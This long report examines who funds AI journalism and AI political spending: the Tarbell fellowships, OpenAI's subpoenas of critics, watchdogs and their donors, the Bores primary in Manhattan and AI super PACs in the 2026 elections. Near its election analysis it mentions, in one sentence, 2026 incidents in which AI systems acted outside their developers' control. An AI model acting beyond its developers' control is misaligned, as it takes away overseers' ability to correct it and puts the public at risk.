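Tarbell names its donors and refuses anonymous gifts above $10,000, according to its fundraising page, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. The Institute for Nonprofit News standard, cited in Proof News' *Donors*, is slightly stricter and requires newsrooms to name everyone who gives $5,000 or more. Small donors contribute little to Tarbell, and one public appeal for $400,000 shows only $42,428 raised.

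In the November 14, 2025 Washington Examiner article *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, Robert Schmad accused tech donors of paying to insert reporters who amplified their concerns. He reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. The fellowship grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

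Schmad didn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same newsrooms, so his review can't show that the funding changed the coverage. The subjects he found suspect included deepfakes, cheating and data centers' energy use, which reporters without Tarbell money also cover constantly. His point about budgets is stronger, since an outside donor can help decide which subjects still have a reporter when a newsroom is shrinking. NBC took on its Tarbell fellow in September 2025 and announced major layoffs a month later.

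The Examiner returned to the subject in September 2026, during the White House's campaign against effective altruism, with *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier 2026), which said allies of the company were backing organizations that warn about AI. Tarbell does have a financial link of this kind, because Tallinn invested early in Anthropic, as did Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main funder. But Tarbell fellows have written critically about both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Semafor's media reporter Max Tani.

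### OpenAI's complaint to NBC

The dispute over Tarbell's independence reached NBC News, where a Tarbell fellow wrote *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The story reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas, which they saw as intimidation. The subpoenas arose from OpenAI's court fight with Elon Musk. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reported that OpenAI then complained privately to NBC that Tarbell had paid the author. One group in the story, the Future of Life Institute, was a Tarbell donor. NBC quietly added a disclosure of the connection.

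OpenAI had a valid point, since NBC should have told readers about the connection from the start. But according to Tani, OpenAI objected to who had paid for the story, not to what it reported. The subpoenas weren't in dispute. Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called them routine fact-finding. OpenAI declined to discuss the complaint with Tani, so the public knows about it only from Tani's article, though anyone reading NBC's story could see the disclosure.

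In some of the subpoenas, OpenAI also asked who was paying its critics. *The Verge*'s article *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* reported that OpenAI wanted to know all of The Midas Project's funding sources, with dates and amounts. OpenAI suspected that wealthy competitors were funding advocacy groups, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. The founder of Encode, which was also subpoenaed, called any such suggestion about its work false. OpenAI had more reason to ask about the Future of Life Institute's funding, because Musk had given it $10 million in 2015.

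### What the safeguards cover

Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that the center keeps a "strict firewall" between its funding and its fellows' work and never directs coverage, assignments or angles. Tarbell also says it chooses fellows for their journalism and knowledge of AI, not their ideology. Coefficient Giving said it has no part in coverage decisions. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's publisher, Vox Media, said the fellows answer to the newsrooms' own editors, but would not say so on the record.

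These rules meet the basic standard for donor-funded journalism. GIJN's *Strategies To Seek Funding For Investigative Journalism*, a guide from an international network of investigative newsrooms, says donors shouldn't even see drafts. But it also warns that grants for a specific topic may come with limits, and all of Tarbell's money is for AI. The donors can get more reporting on AI's dangers without assigning a story, because a reporter who covers AI full time will find some of those dangers.

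A firewall also can't fully remove fellows' career incentives. Tarbell has paid for some to stay at their newsrooms for another 12 months, so a fellow may not want to disappoint the center. No public evidence shows that Tarbell has used these extensions to influence a story. Semafor itself took a Tarbell fellow in 2025 but ended the arrangement after several weeks, before publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani advised editors to think twice about accepting reporters paid by an outside group with a point of view.

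Tarbell has since begun funding newsrooms directly. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) describes a program to give at least $10 million to newsrooms, media ventures and reporting series by the end of 2027. The first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR podcast, and NPR will get a separate $250,000, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). By comparison, 16 fellows at the maximum stipend cost about $1.1 million a year. A newsroom can give up one fellow fairly easily, as Semafor did, but giving up a whole reporting team would be harder.

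OpenAI also pays news organizations. *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company promised another $10 million, half of it in credits for its own products, to a Lenfest Institute program that helps newsrooms use AI. Lenfest's fellows mostly build tools and don't report on AI companies, so OpenAI has less chance to influence coverage through them. OpenAI's licensing deals involve newsrooms more directly. Axios disclosed in *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) that OpenAI licenses some of Axios' archive and helps pay for the outlet's expansion into new cities. Time, The Guardian and Vox Media have hosted Tarbell fellows and have also signed deals with OpenAI, so those newsrooms have had financial ties to both sides.

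### Newsletters, watchdogs and trackers

The other investigators differ in who pays them and in what they use as evidence.

| Investigator | Who pays | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Mainly Coefficient Giving | Election and tax filings, interviews |
| The Midas Project and its publication, Model Republic | Individuals and the Survival and Flourishing Fund in its early months; no full list of later donors | Website code, social media posts, client lists |
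| Campaign Legal Center, Issue One and OpenSecrets | Mostly foundations and individuals | Election, lobbying and company records |
| Public Citizen | Individuals and foundations; it refuses corporate and government money | Public records, policy research |
| Tech Influence Watch | Readers | FEC filings |
| Bull Moose Project | Undisclosed | Grant and donation records, estimates of future giving |

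Transformer's staff openly share their donors' main concern. In *Editorial standards and ethics*, they say they believe AI might soon reshape society and could pose risks to all of it. They promise to disclose their funding when they write about their funders, to seek a reply from anyone they criticize, and not to own shares in individual companies they cover. Their reporting is better evidence of independence than these promises, because they exposed Public First Action's hidden donors and its payment through Latino Victory Fund, which embarrassed the side their funders generally support.

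The Midas Project is harder to assess. The group says on its donation page, *The Midas Project*, that it takes no money from the companies it monitors or from their leaders. Johnston wrote in an early funding application, on Manifund's *The Midas Project* page, that his largest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from Tallinn. The ban evidently doesn't cover people who have invested in those companies. One reader commented under Johnston's article on the news site without reporters, suggesting that he disclose his own funding sources.

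Johnston's group has answered part of that question. In 2025, it and the Tech Oversight Project published *The OpenAI Files*, a critical collection of records. They said they had received no money or help for it from Musk, Anthropic or any other OpenAI competitor, according to The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* (2025). That rules out direct corporate backing for one project but doesn't identify the group's current donors.

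The campaign finance groups have a different kind of interest. Campaign Legal Center and Issue One want tighter rules on money in politics, so they have reason to present any large donor as a problem, including Anthropic. OpenSecrets mainly turns government filings into searchable databases. Public Citizen campaigns for AI regulation, so it is a participant in this dispute as well as a watchdog. None of the four has to name all its donors publicly. But their spending tallies don't require much trust, because other people can reproduce them from the same records.

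Molly White runs Tech Influence Watch, which she describes as "entirely reader-funded" on her page *Election results*. She therefore doesn't depend on large donors, though people who pay for a technology critic's newsletter probably expect criticism of technology companies. Even with reader funding, her tracker appears to have counted some of Leading the Future's money twice, but other people could find the error by checking the FEC filings.

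### Critics of the safety donors

In its $43 billion report, the Bull Moose Project demanded more openness from safety groups but didn't name its own donors. The Pixel Envy blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* found that the project shares an address and financial ties with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees. These connections suggest who Bull Moose's political allies are, but they don't show that an AI company paid for its report.

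The blog also criticized the New York Post's story on the report. The Post quoted Nathan Leamer, head of Build American AI, on safety groups' money without telling readers who funds his own group.

The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) makes a similar attack on AI safety researchers, comparing them with the experts who advised social media companies on disinformation. Part of its case against METR, a group that evaluates AI models, is that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. Such associations can't show that METR's evaluations are wrong. The foundation itself can keep its donors' names private.

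Some journalism funders don't fit into either of these two camps. The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that supports reporting, gives each of its AI fellows up to $25,000. Its announcement of the 2026 class, *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, criticizes both technology companies' grants to the media and "extinction narratives."

### Judging a finding by its evidence

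Readers can seldom tell whether a donor influenced an investigator, but they can look at the evidence for each claim. Public filings are the easiest to check, since anyone can download them and redo the arithmetic. Documents a reporter obtained are also strong evidence if they are published. Otherwise readers must trust that the reporter has described them fairly. Claims from unnamed sources require the most trust, so the investigator's funding and record of accuracy matter most there. Looking at the evidence for each claim can't reveal bias in the choice of whom to investigate.

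Tax returns support one finding against the industry side, whatever the motives of the investigators' funders. Transformer reported that Leamer's earlier group, the Digital First Project, was really a project of a nonprofit called American Resolve. Targeted Victory, Leamer's employer at the time, had created American Resolve. The nonprofit reported spending $665,878 in 2022 and 2023, of which $544,443 (82 percent) went to Targeted Victory. Leamer replied that Transformer's funders were on "an ideological crusade to stop American leadership in AI."

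Transformer also raised a possible conflict of interest. The Washington Post reported in 2022 that Meta had hired Targeted Victory to turn the public against TikTok, and the Digital First Project ran ads against TikTok the next year. American Resolve doesn't name its donors in the returns, so they can't show whether Meta paid for the ads. Leamer did not provide a donor list when Transformer asked for one.

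A finding against the safety side relies partly on documents that the Washington Examiner obtained. The newspaper's article *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* concerns Ben Buchanan, who went from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology to work on AI in the Biden White House. Open Philanthropy's grants, which readers can check in public records, made up almost all the center's funding at the time.

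The evidence on Buchanan's pay depends more on the Examiner's account of its documents. According to the newspaper, Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month. This arrangement is good evidence of a close connection between the center and the White House. But taxpayers ultimately covered his pay, so the documents don't show that Open Philanthropy was paying a White House official. Salary records also can't show which policies he changed.

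## What the attention changed in the 2026 elections

Candidates in a Democratic House primary in Manhattan argued openly about AI money, which gave voters there the best chance to act on news about who was paying for AI politics. In many other races, the ads gave voters little reason to suspect that AI donors were involved.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Representative Jerry Nadler announced in September 2025 that he would give up his seat in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the winner of the June 23, 2026 primary was almost certain to go to Congress. The candidates included Micah Lasher, a state assemblyman who had once worked for Nadler; Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy; George Conway, a former Republican lawyer known for attacking Trump; and Nina Schwalbe, a public health expert (Nichols, 2026, *How a New York Primary Wound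 Up at the Center*). Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and co-author of the RAISE Act, entered the race in October 2025.

Bores was the only candidate for Congress that the Leading the Future network opposed that cycle. In one of its early ads, the network argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation," according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public. It also attacked him over immigration enforcement because of his past work for Palantir. In a liberal district, that attack was more likely to lose him votes than a dispute about state AI laws.

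Bores made the attacks a campaign theme. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that he warned the spending would scare other lawmakers away from regulating AI, and that he became a national example of a politician up against technology money. He also argued that a vote for his opponents was a vote for unregulated AI. That was unfair to Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

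Bores's campaign had raised $3.65 million by June 3, about $1 million more than Lasher's. The filings don't show how many donors gave because of Leading the Future's attacks. Schlossberg and Conway each raised more than Bores, though the group had not attacked either of them.

### Why the totals differ

Bores soon had more AI money behind him than against him. Six days before the primary, Brown and colleagues put the spending at more than $7 million against him and more than $10 million for him. They reported that the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, an investor in Anthropic, had pledged another $3.5 million to help him.

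Later counts differ on how much was spent for Bores, though they agree on how much was spent against him. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) lists $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him and about $15 million from Public First for him. Sledge found that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on the race, which would leave about $13 million for Public First.

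Neither article explains the $2 million gap. The most likely reason is that the reporters added up different filings, because super PACs report large ad purchases within a day or two and then list them again in their regular filings, sometimes with corrections. Larsen's separate super PAC could also cause confusion, because it had spent nearly $2 million on Bores shortly before the primary. Transformer's tracker, which counts Public First's Democratic super PAC by itself, also shows about $15 million, so the higher figure is probably more accurate.

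Public First outspent Leading the Future by more than three to two on either count. Outside groups together spent more than $40 million, the most in any House primary of the cycle. The two AI networks supplied a little over half of that.

Lasher and Schlossberg, who were running against Bores, both said that Larsen's support would make him a puppet of the cryptocurrency industry. Voters who followed the race therefore heard objections to the donors on both sides.

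### Coordination and Dream NYC

Dream NYC, a super PAC partly funded by employees of AI companies, raised concern that its close ties to Bores's campaign might have involved illegal coordination.

If a super PAC coordinates an ad with a campaign, the law treats the cost as a contribution to the candidate, which super PACs may not make. The FEC looks at who paid for the ad, what the ad said and how the two sides dealt with each other. A request from the campaign can be enough to break the rule, and so can a shared consultant who passes along the campaign's private plans. But a super PAC may use anything a campaign posts publicly, and its staff are allowed to know the candidate well.

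Close ties are therefore a good reason to investigate, but they don't prove a violation. The concern has led to no public finding against Dream NYC or Bores, but the FEC had too few commissioners before the primary to investigate anyone.

### Lasher's narrow win

Lasher won with 41,940 votes (38.9 percent). Bores came second with 37,637 (34.9 percent), and Schlossberg received 10.9 percent. Public First spent roughly $400 for each vote Bores received.

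Leading the Future achieved its immediate goal of keeping Bores out of Congress. But Lasher, who beat him, also supported the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. When The New Yorker asked Bores to name a policy on which he and Lasher disagreed, he couldn't. In the fall, Lasher called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, which Hashim and Irwin described as "hardly a win for Leading the Future."

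Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had all employed him and all supported him, according to Strauss (2026), in *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*. Much of the Upper West Side's political establishment also supported him. He won that area comfortably and did better than expected on the Upper East Side, which Bores represented in the Assembly.

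Nathan Calvin of Encode, the AI policy group, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash had brought him close to winning. The polls only partly support this. In early February, Schoen Cooperman Research had Bores at 9 percent and Lasher at 8. By mid-May, Emerson College had them at 20 and 22. Lasher gained at least as much as Bores without any attacks from Leading the Future, while Schlossberg and Conway lost support. The polls came from different firms, but they make it hard to credit the backlash with all of Bores's rise, and Public First's millions must also have helped him.

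Crediting Leading the Future with Bores's defeat is just as hard. He lost by about 4,300 votes out of nearly 108,000, and $8 million in attack ads could plausibly have swayed that many voters. But the ads also made him better known, brought him sympathetic news coverage and gave Public First a reason to spend more than Leading the Future did, so nobody can say how he would have done if both networks had stayed out.

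Before the vote, Molly White, who tracks technology money in politics, told NPR that the winning side would use the result to threaten other candidates. Leading the Future did not do so openly. Asked about Bores's loss, its co-leader Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who wanted national rules "with strong and smart guardrails." Calvin took this restraint as an admission that the group had not caused the defeat. A simpler explanation is that the winner also supported the RAISE Act, so Leading the Future could hardly celebrate.

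### The money in November

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to White's tracker, which Sataua cites. That total includes spending by groups that want stricter AI laws and groups that oppose them. Leading the Future's network spent slightly less than half of it.

Many headlines used a much larger number, $250 million, which includes cryptocurrency money. Crypto's share was $170 million, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). The combined figure can give a misleading picture of how AI money did. The morning after the election, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that the two industries' super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races with a declared winner. But about $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio's Senate race,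 which Democrat Sherrod Brown won.

Brown's victory still matters for AI because Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that had taken credit for defeating him in 2024. He returned two years later despite the most expensive campaign the industry had ever run. Fairshake pointed out that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races. White found that Fairshake had won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

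AI groups spent far less on contested November races, which had received only 5 percent of their direct spending by late October. The two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Sledge, about two-fifths of it on Bores's race. The November results therefore provide little evidence about whether the groups' ads work, but more about what happened to the candidates who had accepted, or at least received, the networks' help.

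The table lists some of the more competitive races in which AI groups took sides, with the amounts Sataua and White reported. The groups spent some of the money in the primaries.

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: nearly $5 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |
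| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R). Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D). Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |
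| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R). Larsen's super PAC: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) | Rutinel won |

Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," according to Stan. But its own candidates lost in Florida and Alabama. A Democrat supported by Leading the Future won the Florida race, and Marques lost in Alabama even though Republicans had redrawn the district in their favor.

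### A Democratic year

The candidates' parties predict these results better than their AI backers do. Five of the six Republicans whom AI groups supported in the seven races lost, while both Democrats they supported won. The one Republican winner, Ricketts, was a sitting senator who faced an independent in a conservative state.

A national swing to the Democrats explains most of the results in the table without assuming that voters knew who had paid for the ads. If voters had mainly been punishing opponents of AI regulation, Republicans backed by Public First should have done noticeably better than those backed by Leading the Future. They did not, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest difference.

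It does not fully explain the result in South Carolina, which drew the largest AI investment of any competitive November race. Democrat Annie Andrews beat Darline Graham there by 51.1 percent to 46.6. On the same day, Republicans Alan Wilson and David Stumbo won the state's races for governor and attorney general with 51.6 and 52.3 percent. Graham received about 99,000 fewer votes than Wilson, a gap larger than her losing margin of roughly 92,000.

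The national swing made the state winnable for a Democrat, since the Republican share of South Carolina's House vote fell by almost ten points from 2024. Something specific to this race must also have helped Andrews win. She had called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and used the AI groups' support against her.

Graham also had unusual problems that AI donors didn't cause. Her brother, Senator Lindsey Graham, won his primary in June but died in July. She was appointed to his seat, entered a special primary in August and needed a runoff to win the nomination. Wilson had been attorney general for years and was far more familiar to voters. Comparing the two Republicans can't separate Graham's weaknesses as a candidate from the effect of the nickname or of the money behind it.

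Counts of the AI money spent on her range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million, probably because some include later reports. Even the lowest figure would have bought a lot of advertising. Any help the ads gave her was not enough, and more ads may have made things worse if the money was hurting her.

### Anger at data centers

The best evidence of public anger comes from ballot measures. Voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 measures on election day, according to Stan. A swing against Republican candidates can't easily explain results that lopsided, because ballot measures have no party label. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also concludes that opposition to data centers helped shape important races.

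Data centers are easier to campaign against than a super PAC's donors. Residents can see a proposed site, ask about its water supply and worry about their electric bills, and a local candidate can promise to stop it. Voters have to learn who a donor is and what he wants before they can object to him.

In South Carolina the two issues overlapped. Building the Future, one of the super PACs that supported Graham, was formed to promote data centers, but voters couldn't yet look up its donors. Andrews's nickname for Graham worked anyway because it referred to the data centers rather than the donors.

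Despite anger at data centers, a candidate could still win without opposing them. In Utah's June Republican primary, state legislator Karianne Lisonbee challenged Representative Blake Moore over the Stratos project, a proposed data center that had become controversial because of its size and water use. Moore won without opposing the project outright. He stressed that data centers were important to national security and said that local communities should have a voice in how they use water.

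Data centers also had little to do with Bores's race, in which both leading candidates were critical of the industry. The issue probably mattered most where residents expected a particular project and the two candidates clearly disagreed about it.

### Does naming the donors weaken an ad?

For their 2013 article, *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, the political scientists Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky showed people an interest group's attack ad and told some of them about the group's donors. Those who learned about the financial interests behind the ad tended to discount it.

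In a 2015 article, *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler varied whether an attack ad came from a candidate or an unfamiliar group, and whether participants learned who had funded the group. The group's ad was more effective than the candidate's when participants weren't told who had funded the group. When they were told, the two ads worked about equally well.

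Another study by Dowling and Wichowsky, *Attacks without Consequence?*, helps explain the advantage. In three experiments, participants saw attack ads that were identical except for the named sponsor. A candidate who attacks an opponent usually faces some backlash, but many participants did not connect the candidate with an ad from an outside group, so the group could attack the opponent without the candidate being blamed.

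These findings suggest that exposing a donor has a real but limited effect. In the experiment by Ridout and colleagues, once participants knew who had paid for the attack ad, its persuasiveness fell to about that of an ordinary campaign ad. Several million dollars' worth of ordinary ads would still be valuable to a candidate.

The effect is probably smaller in a real campaign. Participants learned about the donors as part of the experiment, while someone who saw a Think Big ad would have had to look them up or come across a news story about them. All three studies tested attack ads, so they are more relevant to the campaign against Bores than to the rest of Leading the Future's spending, which went to support candidates.

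California requires ads to name a committee's largest donors, which is closer to what the experiments tested. Almost all the candidates favored by the new technology-funded super PACs still won there, though the disclosure may have lost them some votes without changing the results.

A reliable poll could help by asking voters whether AI money would make them less likely to support a candidate. The June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey that Nichols cites measured worry about jobs, not views on AI money. Half of Americans feared AI could put someone in their household out of work. That worry could make AI money a liability, but only for candidates whom voters connect with that money.

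Of the three explanations, exposure of the donors has the weakest support in the November results. The Democratic swing explains most of the losses, and anger at data centers plausibly explains some of the rest, especially in South Carolina. Hashim and Irwin suggested another cause, a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI systems acted outside their developers' control. Those incidents may have made voters more favorable to regulation, regardless of what they knew about campaign money.

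### Donors pull back

The attention had a clearer effect on the donors. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hashim and Irwin. By then Greg Brockman had dropped his plan to give a second $25 million. In October a spokesman for the investor Ron Conway, who had given the network $500,000, was quoted as saying Conway regretted the donation.

Hashim and Irwin partly credit Transformer's own reporting for the backlash against Brockman among OpenAI's employees, a conclusion they have an interest in. Brockman's message to staff is better evidence that the criticism reached him.

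Some donors also came to see their money as a burden for the candidates it was meant to help. In early October, *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* (Dayen, 2026) reported that even the industry's biggest tycoons were holding back for this reason. A few days later, Politico published an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. The remark spread quickly, and *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) presented it as an admission of failure.

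Altman had reasons to say this beyond giving an honest assessment. OpenAI had been trying since June to separate itself from Leading the Future, and criticizing the spending helped. He also spoke a month before the election, so he could not have been judging its results. The remark is good evidence that association with AI super PACs had become embarrassing for OpenAI, but weak evidence about whether the PACs' ads had persuaded voters.

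The Leading the Future network left about $20 million unspent, perhaps partly because it feared hurting its own candidates, though it may also have been saving for the next election. Hashim and Irwin expected it to return in 2028 with a more partisan strategy.

Safety donors did not retreat in the same way. In October, the Guardrails Alliance announced $1.65 million in new gifts, and Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, the author of California's AI safety bills. So general criticism of AI money did not discourage every donor. Industry donors had the less popular position on regulation, and some also had to answer to employees who disagreed with them.

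### What candidates did about AI money

In April, advocacy groups had asked several Democrats to refuse Leading the Future's help. Candidates can't return an independent expenditure, because the money never passes through their campaigns. They can only disown the help in public. Bores publicly rejected a different kind of support, an endorsement from the left-wing group Our Revolution, because of its position on Israel. Candidates can refuse direct gifts from AI executives, but the legal limit is $3,500 per election, so refusing one costs a well-funded campaign very little.

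Some candidates went further and campaigned against the money. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, had sponsored an AI transparency bill that the White House pressed him to drop. Axios reported that he criticized AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money in his state Senate campaign and won his race that June. In Michigan, Democrat Abdul El-Sayed called for a ban on superintelligent AI and won a Senate seat in November. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, had spent just over $1 million supporting his opponent.

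These victories weaken the threat that the Fairshake model depends on. A legislator who favors strict AI laws could look at Bores and worry about becoming the next target, but could also see that Lasher, Fiefia and El-Sayed had supported AI rules and won. The victories don't prove that attacking AI money wins votes, and El-Sayed had the same national swing behind him as other Democrats.

Leading the Future became less consistent about whom it supported. In the fall it spent $200,000 to help Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim and Irwin saw this as a departure from the group's original mission. It also fits Fairshake's practice of supporting likely winners, in this case one who had already co-sponsored a bill that Leading the Future's donors might dislike.

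## Whether the two sides have been examined equally

People on each side say the other receives too little scrutiny. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an article in a partisan newsletter, accuses safety donors of buying alarming press coverage of AI through the Tarbell Center. Safety groups say their critics ask about money to frighten them. They told Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, that the White House adviser David Sacks and OpenAI's Jason Kwon were trying to do this when they questioned the groups' motives in October 2025.

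Nobody appears to have published a count of news coverage that compares the two sides, so claims about which one got more attention are guesses. Existing counts measure other things. Koltai analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns, and Johnston collected posts on X that attacked safety advocates. Birhane and colleagues counted patterns in news articles, but they looked only for corporate influence, so they couldn't have found influence by foundations. It is easier to compare what investigators did and what came of it.

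| Measure | Industry money | Safety money |
|---|---|---|
| Early press investigations | Senate fellows, December 2023; election money, from August 2025 | Horizon fellows, October 2023; election money, from November 2025 |
| Main investigators | Reporters, campaign finance groups, technology watchdogs | Reporters, members of Congress, conservative groups, OpenAI's lawyers |
| Main allegation | Companies are buying weak rules to protect their profits | Donors are spreading an ideology; Anthropic wants rules that hold back rivals |
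| Legal force | One complaint to the FEC, with no public decision | Letters from Congress, a request for a Justice Department investigation, subpoenas from OpenAI |
| Super PAC money with a publicly named source | All of the $76 million given to Leading the Future's network by March 2026; all of Meta's $65 million | About $5.4 million of the $29.7 million given to Public First's super PACs by September 2026 |
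| Known cost to the target | The Brockmans dropped a $25 million gift; Leading the Future dismissed a vendor | Subpoenaed nonprofits had to respond; the White House turned on effective altruism |

### Legal force, disclosure and cost

Nobody in government has forced either side to disclose more about its finances than routine filings require. Campaign Legal Center's complaint about Leading the Future's vendors could lead to subpoenas, but the FEC had too few commissioners to act when it received the complaint. Senator Ted Cruz wrote his letters about safety groups while in the minority, so he couldn't compel answers either. His request to the Justice Department sounded more threatening. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) suggested that the Centre for the Governance of AI might have broken the law. The centre said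 it was aware of the request, according to Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence* (2024), and no public finding against it followed.

Representative Lance Gooden, a Texas Republican, made a similar request in July 2026 with five colleagues. His office's *Gooden Calls for DOJ Probe into Foreign Influence of U.S. AI Policy* warns of foreign-linked nonprofits and "obscure funding streams" that serve China's interests, but it names none of the nonprofits, so it is unclear whether he meant the safety donors.

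During its court fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits and asked some of them who their funders were. These subpoenas are the only legally binding demands known to have reached advocates in this dispute. So a private company with a stake in AI regulation had more power to ask about its critics' money than any watchdog had to ask about Build American AI's.

Public First's funding is harder to trace than Leading the Future's. Anyone can look up who financed Leading the Future's ads, but about four-fifths of the money in Public First's super PACs came through a nonprofit that keeps its donors private. Even the nonprofit's total was unclear last spring. Its leader, Brad Carson, had told the New York Times that his group had raised nearly $50 million, but a spokesman didn't answer when Transformer asked whether Carson meant the nonprofit or the super PACs, and how much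 of the money could go to elections.

The two sides' losses are hard to compare because they differ in kind. Scrutiny helped make Leading the Future lose one of its largest donors. No major safety donor is known to have withdrawn, but the movement that many of them belong to lost whatever goodwill it had in the White House. The attack on that movement may have failed with the public. Forlini reports that anti-AI sentiment seemed to grow after the attack began, and cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

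### Were safety donors singled out in 2023?

The argument that safety philanthropy has faced harsher scrutiny than industry money starts with the sums involved. Politico reported that a billionaire's network had taken over Washington, though the program at the center of the story had started with less than $3 million. Technology companies were spending far more on lobbying, as they had for years, and reporters seldom describe that spending as a takeover. Some effective altruists complained that Politico demanded less proof from the movement's critics than from its defenders. Cruz's 2024 inquiry is stronger evidence than the press coverage, because he announced an investigation of "Big Tech" money but aimed it at a safety donor.

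Politico also scrutinized industry. It exposed the company-backed fellows within two months, and in 2024 it published *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. The article described a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta, with help from Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Politico reported that the campaign had already caused key lawmakers to back away from their more worried rhetoric. This is a bolder claim about influence than anything Politico had shown about the Horizon fellows.

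The fellowships were also newsworthy because a fellow works for the senator, inside the office, without appearing in any lobbying report, while a lobbyist has to register and name a client. *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), on the left-leaning site Naked Capitalism, called the fellowship story important and regretted that it wasn't getting the attention it deserved. The complaint of a double standard therefore fits Cruz much better than it fits Politico.

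### Has the press been gentler on Anthropic?

Since 2025, much of the tracking of AI money has focused on industry. The progressive group Demand Progress built a website, AI Money Watch, to follow Leading the Future's spending. Common Dreams introduced the site by complaining about "a heap of dark money," although Leading the Future's super PACs name their donors and Public First's mostly don't. The Tech Oversight Project accused OpenAI of "outright lies" about its role in the super PAC. This accusation goes further than the public evidence, which doesn't show that the company itself funded or directed the super PAC.

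Weak claims against industry also become stronger as people repeat them, much as Cruz's did against the safety side. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites a "documented case of an AI company apparently funding" an AI-written news site. Its source is Johnston's article about The Wire by Acutus, which did not show that an AI company had paid for the site.

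Anthropic let reporters believe for two months that its $20 million could pay for campaign ads. Transformer, a safety-funded outlet of the kind Dossier distrusts, corrected the error. Dossier calculates that Tarbell pays more than $7,600 on average for each article it supports, but that figure doesn't show that anyone slanted the articles.

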